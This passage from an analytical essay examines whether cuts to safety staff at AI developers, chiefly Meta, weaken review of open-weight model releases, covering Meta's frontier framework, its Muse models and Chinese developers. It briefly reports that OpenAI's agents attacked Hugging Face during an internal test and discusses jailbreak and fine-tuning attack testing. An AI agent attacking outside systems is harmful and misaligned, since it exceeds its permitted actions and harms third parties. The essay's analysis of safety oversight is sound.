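The same loss of review does three times as much damage at the open developer (0.9 ÷ 0.3). This ratio depends only on how much each developer can correct later, so it is the same for any size of cut.

The closed developer in the example needs enforcement staff to correct 70% of the flaws its review misses, though. Tse and colleagues think closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds, but only if the company's internal governance works. If the closed developer dismissed those staff and corrected only 30% of the missed flaws, a weak review would leave 3.5 flaws uncorrected instead of 1.5. The open developer would lose much less by dismissing its enforcement staff, because they can't see private copies of the model.

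Some accidents also happen before a company releases anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when it made no difference whether OpenAI planned to publish the weights. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers loss of control about as likely with internal use as with any kind of release. It expects cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to come mainly from people misusing a released model, and the argument about open weights is strongest for those risks.

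### Open releases need more testing

Publishing weights also gives evaluators more to do. Under its framework, Meta tests a closed model against attackers who can send requests and try the best available jailbreaks. For an open-weight model, it also considers attackers who can train the model further, so its evaluators must also do worst-case testing. A team just large enough to test closed models could be too small for open ones, even if nobody has left.

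The first risk rating also matters more for an open model. Meta rates a model before adding safeguards, and it can release one rated "high" only if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". As an illustration, the framework would require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, SecureBio's test of risky biology questions, and at least 40% under typical attacks.

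If an open model is too dangerous to publish without its refusals, the company has few other ways to make it safe enough. If an evaluator wrongly rates such a model "moderate", that mistake alone will probably lead to its release.

In the framework, Meta promises its director of alignment and risk enough staff, money and computing power for this work, but doesn't give amounts. The director reports to the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who has final approval under the framework and also runs the lab that builds the models.

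### Meta's safety teams and releases

Meta made its first relevant cut in September 2022, before Llama, when it ended its Responsible Innovation team. The team's roughly two dozen engineers, ethics experts and others had helped product groups look for potential harms since 2018. Meta said most of them would get other jobs in the company but didn't guarantee it, according to Fortune (2022).

Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023, as Fortune (2026) recounts. After the first version leaked, it let anyone download the newer ones.

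In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team. Most members went to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the members would still support such work across Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

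Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, gave TechTarget two possible reasons for the change. The team may not have contributed enough to revenue, or Meta may have wanted its members to do the same work from other parts of the company. Both could be true. If the second is, former members' names should have kept appearing on safety work for later Llama models, which someone could check.

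In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of its products' privacy and social risks. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones. However, the documents listed AI safety among the areas Meta was considering automating. Business Insider reported that in October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for them.

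In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The company reorganised its AI work that year and stopped publishing weights.

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a safety report on the model and the new version of the company's framework.

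On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Meta said it had evaluated the model against its own framework before releasing it, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published that day, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety". According to Reporter.gr, he also announced that Meta's board would decide whether new models met safety criteria that the board had approved. This is a limited check on the executive who builds the models, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who disagreed with him.

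Meta published a much larger model on 15 October. The model has 816 billion weights and runs on two high-end Mac desktop computers, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Those computers are expensive for one person, but the user doesn't need a data centre or a hosting company that could cut them off.

Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results in the model's documentation but said the full evaluation report would follow. The framework calls for reports "in a timely manner", so the delay didn't necessarily break a rule. A critic who found a mistake in a late report on a closed model could still persuade the company to withdraw the model, but Meta couldn't withdraw these weights once it had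 published them, so the report could only influence its next decision.

### Did Meta's staffing and release policy move together?

Meta's history mostly doesn't fit the worrying pattern of a company cutting safety staff while becoming more open. Meta published Llama models both before and after it broke up the Responsible AI team, and it cut risk staff in 2025 as it was moving towards closed models. When it returned to open weights in 2026, it had a more detailed framework than before and was giving its board a new role.

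Commercial reasons explain the changes in release policy at least as well as safety does. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta turned to proprietary models it could charge for after Llama had underwhelmed Silicon Valley. The Indian Express links the change to Meta having fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg's caution in July 2025 may have been sincere, but it also suited a company that was about to start charging for access.

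It's unclear whether the Responsible AI team ever reviewed a Llama model before release. Verdict describes its main task broadly, as preventing harm from Meta's AI. Startup Daily gives a narrower example, checking whether training data was diverse enough. If the team worked mainly on such problems, breaking it up probably made little difference to whether Meta would notice that a Llama model could help with a weapon. Companies that build on an open model can also correct some of its biases themselves, and they have a reason to.

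If the team did review releases, its members may have continued to do so after the move. But most of them would then have been working for the group developing generative AI, leaving them in a weaker position to oppose a launch. Meta, an open developer with a dissolved safety team, failed to publish an assessment of its most advanced open models of 2025, but no public evidence connects this lapse in disclosure to the team's closure.

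By the time OpenAI published gpt-oss, it had closed two safety teams and divided much of its preparedness work among several groups. Yet it tested the model more aggressively than other open developers were known to test theirs. It may have recognised that an open release needed more care and found the staff for it. Judging its review of gpt-oss by the number of safety teams it had dissolved would therefore have been misleading.

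### Can outsiders replace internal staff?

Meta points out in its framework that the wider research community can inspect an open model. Outsiders can do some of a safety team's work, with the advantage that the developer can't fire them for an unwelcome result. Tse and colleagues add that a large community may find threats the developer missed, which could eventually justify publishing more capable models. They caution that this depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

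Most of these people start work after the weights have been published and can't be recalled, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They also usually can't compare the released model with earlier versions that might show where a problem began.

Outside researchers' findings after a release can still help with the next one, because developers often reuse data and training methods. This works for recurring faults, such as refusals that are easy to remove, but not for abilities that first appear in the new model.

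Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release, which solves much of the timing problem. A developer with a small safety team could use this access to get more testing than it could do alone. It would still need employees who understood the auditors' findings and managers willing to delay the model because of them, since outside auditors may have no power over the release.

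### Chinese developers

Little is public about safety staffing at the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models, so outsiders often can't tell whether it has been cut. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had "10+" technical safety staff. Three of its employees are named contributors to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, but serving on it may be a small part of their jobs. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, and the institute didn't survey Moonshot.

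These numbers are hard to compare with those from American companies. Z.ai's "10+" doesn't show how many of those people test models before release. The 25 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team did research, and Z.ai may not have an equivalent group. A fair comparison would also account for the number and capability of the models each company publishes.

The lack of information matters because many people build on Chinese models. Stanford HAI counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models, and reports that Chinese models were the basis for 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025. A flaw that one company's reviewers miss can spread into many other products.

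Stanford HAI also notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power than companies such as Alibaba. Worst-case testing uses the same scarce chips as training, so these companies may find it harder to test thoroughly, however many safety staff they have. They could share some of the work with outside testers, as DeepSeek did with Concordia AI, but those testers would need the weights before publication to do worst-case testing.
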